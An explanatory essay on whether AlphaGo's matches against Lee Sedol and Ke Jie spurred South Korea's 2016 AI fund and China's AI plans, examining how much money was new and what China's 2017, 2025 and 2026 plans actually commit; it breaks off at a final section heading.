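# AlphaGo, national AI investment races and the openness of AI research

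## What happened in the AlphaGo matches, and why did governments notice?

AlphaGo is a program that plays Go, a board game popular in China, South Korea and Japan. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built it. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. South Korea announced a national AI fund in 2016. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Journalists and investors soon linked these events and said the matches had set off a race between governments in AI.

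### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and wins by enclosing more of the board than the opponent. The rules take a few minutes to learn, but the game has too many possible positions for any computer to search through them all. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016) that Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, and over a googol (a one with a hundred zeros) times as many as chess.

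Besides the game's size, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, cites the difficulty of evaluating a position. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a group that looks strong may turn out to be lost thirty moves later. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on custom hardware that generated positions very fast and on rules of thumb from chess champions, as Kai-Fu Lee recounts in *AI Superpowers* (2018). That approach did not carry over to Go. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the best Go programs before 2015 played like good amateurs and beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. Hyung-Gu Lynn, a scholar of Korea at the University of British Columbia, wrote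 during the Seoul match that most experts had thought a computer win over a top professional was about ten years off.

AlphaGo combined a search through possible sequences of moves with two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical connections adjusted during training. Given a board position, the policy network proposes likely next moves and the value network estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained the system on 30 million moves by strong human players, until it could predict the human's choice 57 percent of the time (the previous record was 44 percent). AlphaGo then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and training strengthened whatever had led to wins, a method called reinforcement learning. During a match, the program searches only the more promising lines and picks the move most likely to win, regardless of the margin.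 It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. Commentators more than once mistook the resulting moves for blunders.

### Seoul and Wuzhen

AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, by five games to none behind closed doors in London in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result the following January, but few top players took it as a warning. Fan Hui held the second of the nine professional grades, while Lee Sedol held the ninth. Lee Sedol predicted that he would win by a landslide, and Ke Jie predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1.

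Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo on 9, 10 and 12 March 2016, won on 13 March, and lost again on 15 March. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game helped it win, and DeepMind estimated that a human would choose that move once in 10,000 times. Lee's one victory came from a move that DeepMind rated just as improbable.

The match was major national news in South Korea. Youkyung Lee reported for the Associated Press in *Go-playing program AlphaGo defeats human champion 4:1* (2016) that three major television networks and big screens in downtown Seoul carried the last game live, and that the match pushed North Korean threats of a pre-emptive strike out of the headlines. Some Koreans questioned whether the match had been fair. Shops sold more Go boards. Lee Sedol called himself "nearly speechless" after the second loss, and Japan's top player, Iyama Yūta, found the results "frightening".

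Go's political history in China also helps explain why a defeat there could matter to officials. In 1959 Chen Yi, then foreign minister, said that "when the country rises, Go develops", and that the game declines when the country does. The following year a visiting Japanese team lost only two of 35 games, and many Chinese took a further defeat in 1961 as a national humiliation. Nie Weiping became a hero and set off a craze for the game when he beat seven leading Japanese players in team matches that began in 1984, according to *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017).

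Ke Jie played AlphaGo on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017 in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, at an event Google held with the provincial sports authorities. By then the program could give its 2016 version a three-stone head start. Ke Jie lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. Nie, who attended the match, declared the last game over at the 38th move.

### How many people watched

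The usual figure for the Chinese audience of the 2016 match is 280 million. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, wrote that the five games drew "more than 280 million Chinese viewers". The number was in print by July 2017, when The World of Chinese mentioned "280 million live viewers" without specifying a country. Neither passage identifies who counted the viewers. The magazine's account of the match also contains a small error, placing the one-in-10,000 move in the third game instead of the second.

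Google's own numbers are lower. The company estimated that 60 million people in China watched the first game. After the match, Google reported on its blog that "tens of millions" of people had watched live streams in China and that a hashtag on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, had received 200 million page views, though one person can account for many page views. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives a worldwide audience of "over 200 million", and Hassabis repeats that total in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

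An audience of 280 million in China alone is hard to reconcile with "over 200 million" worldwide. It would also have equalled about 38 percent of the 730 million internet users the Chinese government counted at the end of 2016. The figure may add up viewings, since 60 million people watching each of five games would make 300 million, or it may have begun as a world total that a later writer attributed to China. Both explanations are guesses. Google's figure of 60 million for one game is better attested and exceeds the population of South Korea, but it is a company's estimate of the interest in its own event.

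### The blackout of 2017

Far fewer people in China could watch their own champion. A video editor at a Shanghai streaming platform told Quartz that on 19 May, four days before the first game, the platform was ordered not to broadcast the match and called back staff it had already sent to Wuzhen. Three Chinese journalists described similar oral orders. One was told not to mention Google at all, while another could name the company but not write about its products. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (Agence France-Presse, 2017) reported that a written notice leaked online forbade live coverage "in any form", including text commentary. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese outlet, neither the state broadcaster CCTV nor the video site Youku showed the match. Some streaming sites copied the moves onto replica boards as they were played.

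The ban applied to live coverage, and news of the match still spread. After the first game, Joe McDonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, found short reports in Chinese newspapers and on websites, none of which mentioned Google, and no television coverage. Two days later, a Reuters story in Fortune (2017) described wide reporting in local news and on social media, where Ke Jie was posting about the event to about 3.5 million followers.

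A quarrel with Google fits the details of the blackout better than Axios's explanation in *China declares AI war with U.S.*, that Beijing was hiding its champion's humiliation. The orders went out before Ke Jie had lost, though almost everyone expected him to, and some of them concerned Google's name. Google had shut its search site in mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and its logos were visible on the 2017 stream. Still, McDonald called the reason unclear, and Chinese officials do not explain such orders.

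Because of the blackout, the live audience in China for the Wuzhen match was mainly the people in the hall and those who could get around the block. If a live broadcast shocked the Chinese public at large, it was the one from Seoul in 2016. But the Wuzhen audience included Chinese officials, as another Reuters story in Fortune (2017) noted, so the government could draw its own conclusions without a public broadcast.

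### The Sputnik comparison

A "Sputnik moment" is an event that convinces a country it is behind a rival in an important technology. The name comes from the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. In Kai-Fu Lee's telling, Americans watched it cross the night sky and feared that the Soviets had overtaken them. Their government responded by founding NASA and subsidising mathematics and science teaching, and twelve years later an American walked on the moon. Anyone who calls AlphaGo a Sputnik moment is therefore claiming that it shocked a country into believing it trailed a rival, and that the government then spent money it would otherwise have spent later or not at all.

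Within days of the release of China's plan, Axios wrote that the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment, and credited the idea to the *New York Times*. Kai-Fu Lee took up the phrase in his book. He wrote that China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight after the Seoul match, though he granted that the buzz "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. Lee saw the fever firsthand and, as an investor, stood to gain from it. Accounts disagree on which match was the Sputnik moment. Lee dates the fever to March 2016, sixteen months before the plan. The Asia Society, introducing an excerpt from his book, names the Ke Jie match, which ended less than two months before the plan.

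The shock is well documented, at least in South Korea and among Go players. Reports from March 2016 contain less evidence that people thought one country had fallen behind another. The Weibo hashtag was "Man vs. Machine Go Showdown", and Lynn, looking for reasons to worry, wrote about robots replacing workers and didn't mention a rival nation.

A company built AlphaGo, whereas a hostile government launched Sputnik. Reuters reported that the company's American owner came to Wuzhen partly in the hope of persuading China to let it back into the Chinese market. Officials who saw the program as evidence of another country's lead were drawing that conclusion themselves. A national race, in which governments fund or steer AI to match or pass other countries, is easy to confuse with a commercial race, in which companies from any country compete for AI customers, staff and capital. Tencent, a Chinese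 internet company, already had a Go program by 2017, which Ke Jie had beaten, and it would have had reason to compete with Google whether or not the Chinese government took an interest.

Claims about money need the same care, because announced, budgeted and spent sums can differ widely. Announced money is what a government promises in public, budgeted money is what it has approved in a budget, and spent money is what it has actually paid out. Axios wrote that China "intends to spend much, much more" on AI research than the United States, while admitting that nobody had comprehensive numbers. It compared that intention with a White House count of about $1 billion a year in unclassified US government AI research in 2015 and 2016. Kai-Fu Lee instead cites Chinese investors' 48 percent share of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. That funding is largely private capital, and the year was more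 than half over when the plan appeared.

"Openness" is just as loose a word. A frontier lab, meaning a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time, can publish its methods, code, model weights (the numbers that training has set inside a network), training data, computing use or safety tests. Publishing any of these is disclosure, and a lab can release one and keep the rest private. DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in the journal *Nature* and reported how many human moves it had used. According to Wikipedia, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors for the match against Fan Hui. This information was not enough to run AlphaGo, which also required the code and the weights.

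The popular story of AlphaGo and the AI race contains two causal claims. The first is that governments put public money into AI because AlphaGo won, and would have spent less, or spent it later, if Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had beaten it. Spending that came after the matches does not establish this, because a government may have already planned it. The second is that competition between nations makes labs disclose less than they otherwise would. This could be false even if every lab had stopped publishing, because companies have reasons to keep their methods from commercial rivals regardless of any foreign government.

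## Did the match cause South Korea's 2016 AI fund?

South Korea is the strongest case for the claim that AlphaGo's win affected public spending. Lee Sedol lost the last game on 15 March 2016, and on 17 March the government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, roughly $860 million, in AI over five years. In a speech the same day, President Park Geun-hye said that thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", "we have learned the importance of AI before ...". Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, a blog post that reprints the first version of a news report in *Nature*, also mentions newspaper headlines about the country falling behind in a crucial growth industry, the kind of fear that a Sputnik moment requires.

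Officials and advisers also linked the strategy to the match. Later in 2016, Lee Dong-wook of KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates public research programmes, wrote in *A Study on Setting Investment Priorities in Intelligent Information* that the government drew up its strategy as the match raised public interest in AI. "Intelligent information" was the science ministry's term for AI and related technologies. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* likewise presents the strategy as a response to "soaring public attention". Both may be repeating the ministry's own account. Park also had good reason to link a new policy to an event the country had just watched.

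### How much of the trillion was new

*Nature* initially reported that it was unclear whether the government had already set the money aside for AI. Its fuller report said that the 1 trillion won included 138.8 billion already in the 2016 budget. That left 861.2 billion for the four years from 2017 to 2020, or about 215 billion a year. Annual funding would therefore rise by about 55 percent over its 2016 level, a large increase for a research field but far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

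Estimating how much new money the announcement added requires guessing what the government would have spent without it. If funding had stayed at 138.8 billion won a year, the government would have spent 555 billion over the four years, and the announcement added about 306 billion. But funding was already growing. Lee Dong-wook counted 135.2 billion won of AI research in the 2016 budget and projected that annual funding would reach 166.4 billion by 2020, for a total of 744.1 billion over the five years. On that trend, the announcement added only about 256 billion.

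| Government money for AI, 2016–2020 | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Announced total | 1,000 |
| Already in the 2016 budget | 138.8 |
| Remainder for 2017–2020 | 861.2 |
| New money, if funding had stayed at the 2016 level | about 306 |
| New money, if funding had followed Lee Dong-wook's trend | about 256 |

So between a quarter and a third of the trillion won was new money, about $220 million to $265 million at the exchange rate then. AlphaGo's victory could have added at most that much through the fund, and only if the government kept its promise and would have promised none of the new money had Lee Sedol beaten AlphaGo.

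A larger figure of 3.5 trillion won also circulated, which adds 2.5 trillion won of private investment to the government's 1 trillion. Companies might have spent much of that 2.5 trillion on AI anyway, and a government can't commit their money by announcing it.

The existing budget was also poorly suited to a response to AlphaGo, because little of it went to machine learning, the family of techniques that trained AlphaGo's networks. By Lee Dong-wook's count, machine learning got 2.9 billion of the 135.2 billion won, about 2 percent, while brain science and brain engineering got 47.6 billion. Experts who compared the core AI technologies in pairs for the study ranked machine learning first in importance. The study recommended concentrating the extra money on machine learning, brain-inspired chips and systems that combine several kinds of intelligence.

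### The institute and its backers

According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the centrepiece of the announcement was a new research institute near Seoul, which the science ministry called a "pivot" for the country's AI research. Private companies would set it up, and the government would then pay for its core research projects. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* lists the backers as Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT, and Naver, which runs the country's main web portal. Each planned to contribute about 3 billion won, for a total of about 18 billion won, which is less than 1 percent of the private investment included in the 3.5 trillion figure.

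The ministry probably could not have recruited six of the country's biggest companies, and agreed on roughly equal contributions, in the two days after the last game, or even in the eight days after Lee Sedol's first loss. Behind the Black writes that the government "quickly accelerated its plans", which implies that it already had plans.

Other evidence indicates that Korean officials were interested in AI before the match. The headline of a May 2013 press release from the science ministry predicted that Korea's quiz champion in 2017 would be a computer. Kim Byung-woon (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Trends and National Policy Proposals*, called for long-term public research, legal changes and training for specialists. Kim, who worked at a state electronics research institute, submitted the paper on 15 February, more than three weeks before the first game. One of the paper's aims was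 to get Korea out of a "nutcracker", the local term for being squeezed between cheaper and more advanced competitors. So at least one government researcher was already using national rivalry to argue for public AI research before the match.

Park called AI "the fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that was also in use before the match. The World Economic Forum had put it on the agenda of its annual meeting in January 2016. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, cites both that meeting and the AlphaGo shock as reasons the phrase became so important in Korean policy.

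*Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) calls the country's AI policy a "well-worn playbook". South Korean governments have steered money into chosen industries and technologies since the first five-year plan of 1962, so the country would probably have launched an AI programme within a few years whoever won the match. Most likely, the ministry was already preparing a strategy, and the match let it announce the strategy sooner and perhaps with a larger budget. It is impossible to say how much larger without the ministry's drafts from before 9 March.

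### What happened to the money

More announcements followed in 2016. In May, according to the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, the government added intelligent information to its list of strategic industries, with plans to commercialise language and vision technology by 2018 and to use AI at the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics. In August a new science strategy council approved an AI project worth 768 billion won. In December the ministries jointly published a long-term plan for what they called the intelligent information society. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credit the match with making such terms familiar to the general public.

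Those figures are promises, and it is much less clear how much the government paid out. Lee Dong-wook's figure for 2016 is a budget, and the later years are projections. Seven years later, McFaul and colleagues still describe the fund by the sum announced. An audit would also have to account for relabelling. Lee Dong-wook reported fierce competition for research grants after the government announced its large sums, including cases of existing projects relabelled as AI. If a ministry moved an old sensor project under an AI heading, its reported AI spending would rise without any laboratory receiving more money.

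Korean academics were sceptical from the start, and some complained in March 2016 that the money was going to industry instead of universities. Eighteen months later, Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" since the match, though the country had trained too few people to do the work. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at KAIST, saw "little change" in practice but thought that government and business had at last begun to see AI's importance. This was roughly the effect Park had attributed to the shock of the match.

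According to SPRi, a state software-policy institute, the shared institute opened in October 2016. It was still running in April 2019, when its head, Kim Jin-hyung, gave a talk titled *The Role of the Software Policy & Research Institute in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. By then some of its backers were also setting up their own AI research. LG Electronics had opened an AI laboratory in June 2017, and in December 2020 LG (2020) announced a group-wide research institute, with a Google Brain scientist in a senior post. Competing companies were always going to be hard to keep in a shared institute, and a contribution of 3 billion won was a fairly weak commitment.

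### The 2018 plan answered China

Parliament impeached Park in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her the following March, before she could carry out the five-year plan. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, still spoke of the fourth industrial revolution but gave it a more domestic purpose. A Japanese translation of the Moon government's plan, published by the trade agency JETRO, opens with chronic low growth and youth unemployment. It cites central bank estimates that the economy's potential growth rate had fallen from 3.7 percent in 2006–2010 to 2.8 percent in 2016–2020.

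In May 2018 the government announced 2.2 trillion won for AI by 2022, more than double the amount announced in 2016. Synced (2018), an AI news site, compared the two plans and wrote that "this time, the pressure comes from China". China had published its 2030 plan the previous July. OpenGov Asia also described the Korean money as a response to investment by competitors, and compared it with the 100 billion yuan in AI funds that the Chinese city of Tianjin had just announced. That was nearly eight times as much, though both amounts were announced, not confirmed as spent. The Korean plan promised 5,000 specialists, 1,400 of them AI researchers and the rest data managers. Telecompaper's *South Korea to invest KRW 2.2 trillion in AI sector by 2022* (2018) reports more ordinary reasons from Chang Byung-gyu, the head of a presidential committee, who talked of global standards, talent and good jobs.

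Spread evenly over 2018 to 2022, the new plan would come to 440 billion won a year, about twice the rate announced in 2016. But the two plans overlap for three years, so adding them to get 3.2 trillion won may count some of the money twice. The research institute KIST treats both as part of a series of strategies that began in March 2016. On that view, AlphaGo had some lasting influence, because it helped give AI a place in the budget that later governments could enlarge. But by 2018, a national race with China explains the size of the increase better than a two-year-old Go match does.

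Later governments added more programmes. Moon's 2019 strategy aimed to make South Korea the third most digitally competitive country by 2030, and in 2020 a "Digital New Deal" redirected state funds to AI and public data for training it. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, also promised third place.

### The 2027 budget

On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won for 2027, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions (Park Yoon-ho, 2026, *Record 825 Trillion Won Budget Passes the National Assembly*). The 9.4 trillion won for AI reported in the news covers only the science ministry. It is nearly a third of the ministry's budget and 84 percent more than the ministry's AI budget for 2026. According to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year*, the September draft put the ministry's share at 57 percent of all government AI money,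 which implies a total of around 16.5 trillion won.

Little of this resembles the 2016 fund. The largest single item in the draft was 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin-class processors, which would cost almost four times the entire five-year fund. Another 800 billion won was for training data, and 250 billion won was for a scheme to give the whole population access to Korean chatbots and AI agents. The ministry was also paying for Korean AI models through a contest that eliminates companies in stages, whereas the 2016 plan had six rivals share a single institute.

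The final research budget for 2027 allows a fairer comparison with 2016. *Next Year's Government R&D Budget Set at 39.4 Trillion Won* (Jung Jong-oh, 2026) reports 4.0 trillion won for AI research across the government. That is about 29 times the 138.8 billion won of 2016, without adjusting for inflation and with a looser definition of AI. Using the 9.4 trillion won figure instead would give a multiple of 68, but much of the difference would be chip purchases and public services. Both 2027 figures are budgets for a year that has not begun.

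The government's reasons for this budget have little to do with Go. *821 Trillion Won for "Super-Gap Growth"* (Son Ji-hye, 2026) traces the draft to an economic recovery and a semiconductor boom, which gave the state room to invest in AI in the hope of raising the growth rate. South Korea is one of the world's main producers of memory chips, so the AI boom was raising some of the revenue that the government now spends on AI. The ministry wants Korean models that can compete with the best foreign ones, and the official goal is to become one of the top three AI powers. *Korea Puts 9.4 Trillion Won into Becoming a Top-Three AI Power* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae-myung, at the groundbreaking for a data centre on 28 November 2026, described AI as a competition between nations and promised to mobilise the whole government. The chip revenue and the lead of the United States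 and China would be reason enough for such a budget even if Lee Sedol had beaten AlphaGo.

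## What does China's 2030 plan commit the country to?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council released on 20 July 2017, includes no figure for public spending. The only amounts of money in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, are output targets for Chinese AI companies and related industries. South Korea's government, by contrast, named a sum of public money when it announced its AI fund in March 2016.

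### Three steps

The State Council wanted Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020. It wanted some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and the country to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan sets two output targets for each step.

| Deadline | Core AI industry output | Output of related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
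| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

China's target for 2030 is a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates) of core AI industry output, which is the yearly value of what AI firms produce. The target doesn't require any state spending, and China would miss it if the state spent a trillion yuan but the firms produced little.

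The plan's target for the core AI industry rises by about 21 percent a year between 2020 and 2030, but reaching the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan required much faster growth. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, put the industry at around 10 billion yuan when the plan came out, so it would have had to grow fifteenfold in three and a half years. Either the State Council was very ambitious or its officials counted far more companies than CFR did. The plan defines neither "core" nor "related" industries, so whoever compiles the figures can largely decide what to include. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) cites the industry minister as saying that core output had already passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that the plan's drafters might admit that their targets were "educated guesses".

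The State Council also set deadlines for rules: ethical norms in some areas by 2020, the first AI laws and a way of assessing AI's safety by 2025, and a fuller body of law by 2030. It said China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

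### Competition, the army and open source

Near the beginning of the plan, the State Council wrote that "AI has become a new focus of international competition." It warned that the major developed countries were trying to take the lead, and it wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. The plan presents AI as a race between countries, although it names no rival and does not mention AlphaGo.

The reasons that follow are mostly domestic: slower economic growth, an ageing population, environmental limits and "social stability". For the last of these, the State Council wanted AI that could detect shifts in the public's mood. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a commentary published with the translation, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) warned against seeing the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination". They thought Chinese officials were more concerned with problems such as healthcare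 costs and city traffic. The plan's text supports this reading, since it has far more on farms, factories, courts and elderly care than on other countries.

The plan devotes one paragraph to military use and mentions it occasionally elsewhere. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions and defence equipment, and new AI technology to become "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". It also wanted defence research to find civilian uses. Elsa Kania, one of the translators, cautioned in the same commentary that moving breakthroughs between the military and civilian sectors would not necessarily be straightforward.

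The plan has four basic principles: technological leadership, systematic planning, a dominant role for the market, and "Open-Source and Open." The last begins "Advocate the concept of open-source sharing" and calls for companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together. It then calls for civilians and the military to share research. So "open" partly means sharing among Chinese institutions, including the military, rather than publishing for anyone to read.

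Other passages cover resources that outsiders could use, such as open-source software platforms, public datasets and standard test data. But the State Council also asked for stronger protection of intellectual property and for research on how AI affects state secrecy. No clause obliges a company to disclose anything, so a Chinese lab could keep its best model private without going against the plan.

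### From the State Council to a hospital

The plan's aims for medicine, for example, include "intelligent image recognition", which covers software that reads medical scans, but the plan sets no standard or deadline for it. The State Council put a group of senior officials in charge of overall coordination and gave the daily work to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which would house a new office for the plan and help check progress every year. An advisory committee followed in November 2017, according to *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020).

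Ministries then turn the aims into action plans. The industry ministry issued the first, for 2018 to 2020, in December 2017. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry wanted China's best imaging system to detect more than 95 percent of common diseases of the brain, lungs, eyes and other organs by 2020, with under 5 percent false positives and under 1 percent false negatives. A system with under 1 percent false negatives would detect more than 99 percent of cases, so the 95 percent presumably measures something else. The ministry also wanted 96 percent accuracy in Chinese speech recognition, 85 percent in translation between Chinese and English, and open-source platforms for training AI on large clusters of computers. It pointed to existing funds to pay for the work, including those of Made in China 2025, a high-tech manufacturing programme, and encouraged local governments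 to invest more.

Local governments do much of the remaining work. Roberts and colleagues explain that provincial leaders have good reason to take up a national priority quickly, because they serve short terms and win promotion through economic performance. To earn credit for carrying out the plan, a city could subsidise an imaging start-up or offer its hospitals as test sites. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, counted at least 30 AI policies from more than 20 provinces by the end of 2018. Local governments' share of China's public spending on science and technology also grew, from 48 percent in 2007–2011 to 59 percent in 2015–2016.

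This competition can be wasteful. Roberts and colleagues note that local spending gets no effective review and that officials expect Beijing to rescue failed projects. East coast provinces earlier built large ports more for prestige than for trade, and ended up with too many.

The central government also chose Tencent to lead in medical imaging, Baidu in self-driving cars and Alibaba in smart cities. These "national champions" agree to work on the government's aims in return for an advantage in bidding for contracts, easier access to finance and sometimes protection of their market share. In the plan itself, the government names no company and only asks "leading and backbone enterprises" to take the initiative. The champions still competed with one another, since all of them were developing smart-city technology, Alibaba's designated field. Under the plan, AI would also help courts collect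 evidence and analyse cases, but as of April 2020 the government had not picked a champion for that.

The State Council funds basic research through what it called "1+N". The "1" is a new megaproject, a large state research programme, for AI theory and widely shared technologies. The "N" stands for other national programmes that should now support AI, including those for chips, brain science and quantum computing, and the National Natural Science Foundation. The plan again gives no sum. Its general instruction on resources begins "Fully use existing finances", which leaves plenty of room for the kind of relabelling that happened in South Korea.

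### A wish list, and not a moonshot

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, called the plan a "wish list" in an article for the think tank MacroPolo (2018). He argued that central planning is too blunt a tool for a technology with so many uses, so Beijing has to rely on private companies, urged on by local officials. In The China Project's summary, *China's AI 'wish list,' and how it works*, the central government is handing local governments hundreds of ideas for "gifts", from maritime robots to smart fisheries. Roberts and colleagues also call the plan a wish list and add that it is "highly incentivised".

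Most of the plan fits this description. Its four boxes, on theories, technologies, platforms and infrastructure, list 24 headings without ranking them or giving costs, and the State Council wanted companies to choose their own technical routes. The plan sets no percentage targets for accuracy. The ones Sheehan mentions come from the industry ministry's action plan.

For the ministries, the plan is more than a wish list, because it contains instructions that they could fail to carry out. The State Council told the science ministry to set up an office, launched a megaproject and directed existing research programmes to make room for AI. Roberts and colleagues make a similar point about companies, noting that the chosen champions have assigned fields while other companies can pick the parts that suit them.

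Rogier Creemers, another of the translators, wrote in the 2017 commentary that the plan "is not a moonshot", since sending someone to the moon and back was a simple, clear objective. Creemers compared the plan to a letter to Santa, with little on how to get the things on the list "other than by throwing money at the problem". Some phrases, Creemers wrote, were included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy.

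He is right about the goals. There is no test for being the world's primary innovation centre, and the output targets depend on undefined categories. Even the megaproject, the closest thing to a moonshot in the plan, ranges from swarm intelligence to research on AI's social effects. The best evidence against his view is a line about using the socialist system to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", which does sound like the Apollo programme, but the next principle gives the market the dominant role. His remark about money is less accurate, because the plan doesn't say how much is available.

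Creemers wrote that officials had spent "real political capital" on the plan, and he expected considerable resources to follow. His co-authors Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the involvement of the science ministry, which was losing influence and had tied AI to virtually every other notable science programme. They noted that private companies had the data and could pay the best researchers, so if China did lead in some applications by 2030, "it may not be a government plan that makes the difference".

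In practice, the plan committed ministries to organise and report, and ambitious local officials could see from it what would please Beijing. It did not commit the treasury to spending a set amount or any company to achieving a particular result.

### AI Plus, August 2025

Eight years later the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread the use of AI across the economy, public services and government. Zhang and Huo (2025), in a commentary for the *People's Daily*, present it as a successor to "Internet Plus", a similar campaign from 2015. The guidelines, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), set targets for adoption but none for output. Adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should pass 70 percent by 2027 and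 90 percent by 2030.

The State Council did not specify what the 70 percent is a share of. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so China might get much of the way to the target just because people replace their phones.

Coordination moved from the science ministry to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, which suits a policy more about using AI than inventing it. The other policy tools are familiar. Ministries have followed with plans for their own sectors, including CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) on energy and CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which aims to select 1,000 model companies. The State Council promised more fiscal support, government purchasing and "patient capital", but gave no amount. Sheehan,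 in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, ranks AI Plus below the 2017 plan in importance. His case against it includes that private investment is slumping and local governments are short of cash, and the 2017 plan had relied heavily on both.

AI Plus goes further than the 2017 plan on open source. The State Council encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' degrees and in staff evaluations, and wanted Chinese projects to have international influence. It did not require companies to release their models. Zhang and Huo, one of whom works for the NDRC, describe open and closed models as complementary. The State Council dropped the 2017 plan's military section and its warning about international competition, and instead called AI an "international public good".

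### The Five-Year Plan, March 2026

Both subjects came back within seven months, in the new Five-Year Plan that China's legislature adopted on 12 March 2026. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that the plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, calls in its military chapters for "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and quicker military adoption of civilian technology. Its opening chapter describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever". AI Plus probably left these subjects out because it was a civilian economic policy, not because Beijing had lost interest.

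The new plan also mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the Five-Year Plan of 2021, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). It incorporates AI Plus and adds a large programme for chips, computing power and training data, because American export controls now limit China's access to advanced chips. It also encourages researchers to explore "pathways towards general AI", meaning systems with broad abilities instead of a single skill. The plan continues to support open source, though Chorzempa notes that it does not stop a lab such as Alibaba's from keeping its models closed.

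MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China is promising "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and quantum technology. In EUCLERA's translation, the equivalent phrase, "unconventional measures", applies to a list that includes chips, machine tools and basic software. AI appears in the next section, in milder language. AI depends on chips, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

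The new plan also tries to restrain the local competition that the 2017 plan encouraged. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the power grid could support them. Beijing now wants more say over where new computing capacity goes.

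Of these documents, the Five-Year Plan states most clearly what a Chinese target obliges anyone to do. It has 20 headline indicators, of which eight are binding and 12 "anticipatory". The government assigns responsibility for the binding ones, which include grain capacity, forest cover and carbon emissions, to particular regions and departments. For industrial development, it only promises to create favourable conditions. None of the 20 indicators is specific to AI. The closest is an anticipatory target for the digital economy's core industries to grow from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP. If the same distinction applies to the 2030 plan's output targets, they are forecasts that officials should help to achieve, and no one in particular is accountable for missing them.

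The State Council set the largest of those targets in 2017, before modern chatbots existed, and the government still uses it. On 6 March 2026, NDRC head Zheng Shanjie told a press conference that China's AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026).

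## Did AlphaGo cause China's 2030 plan?

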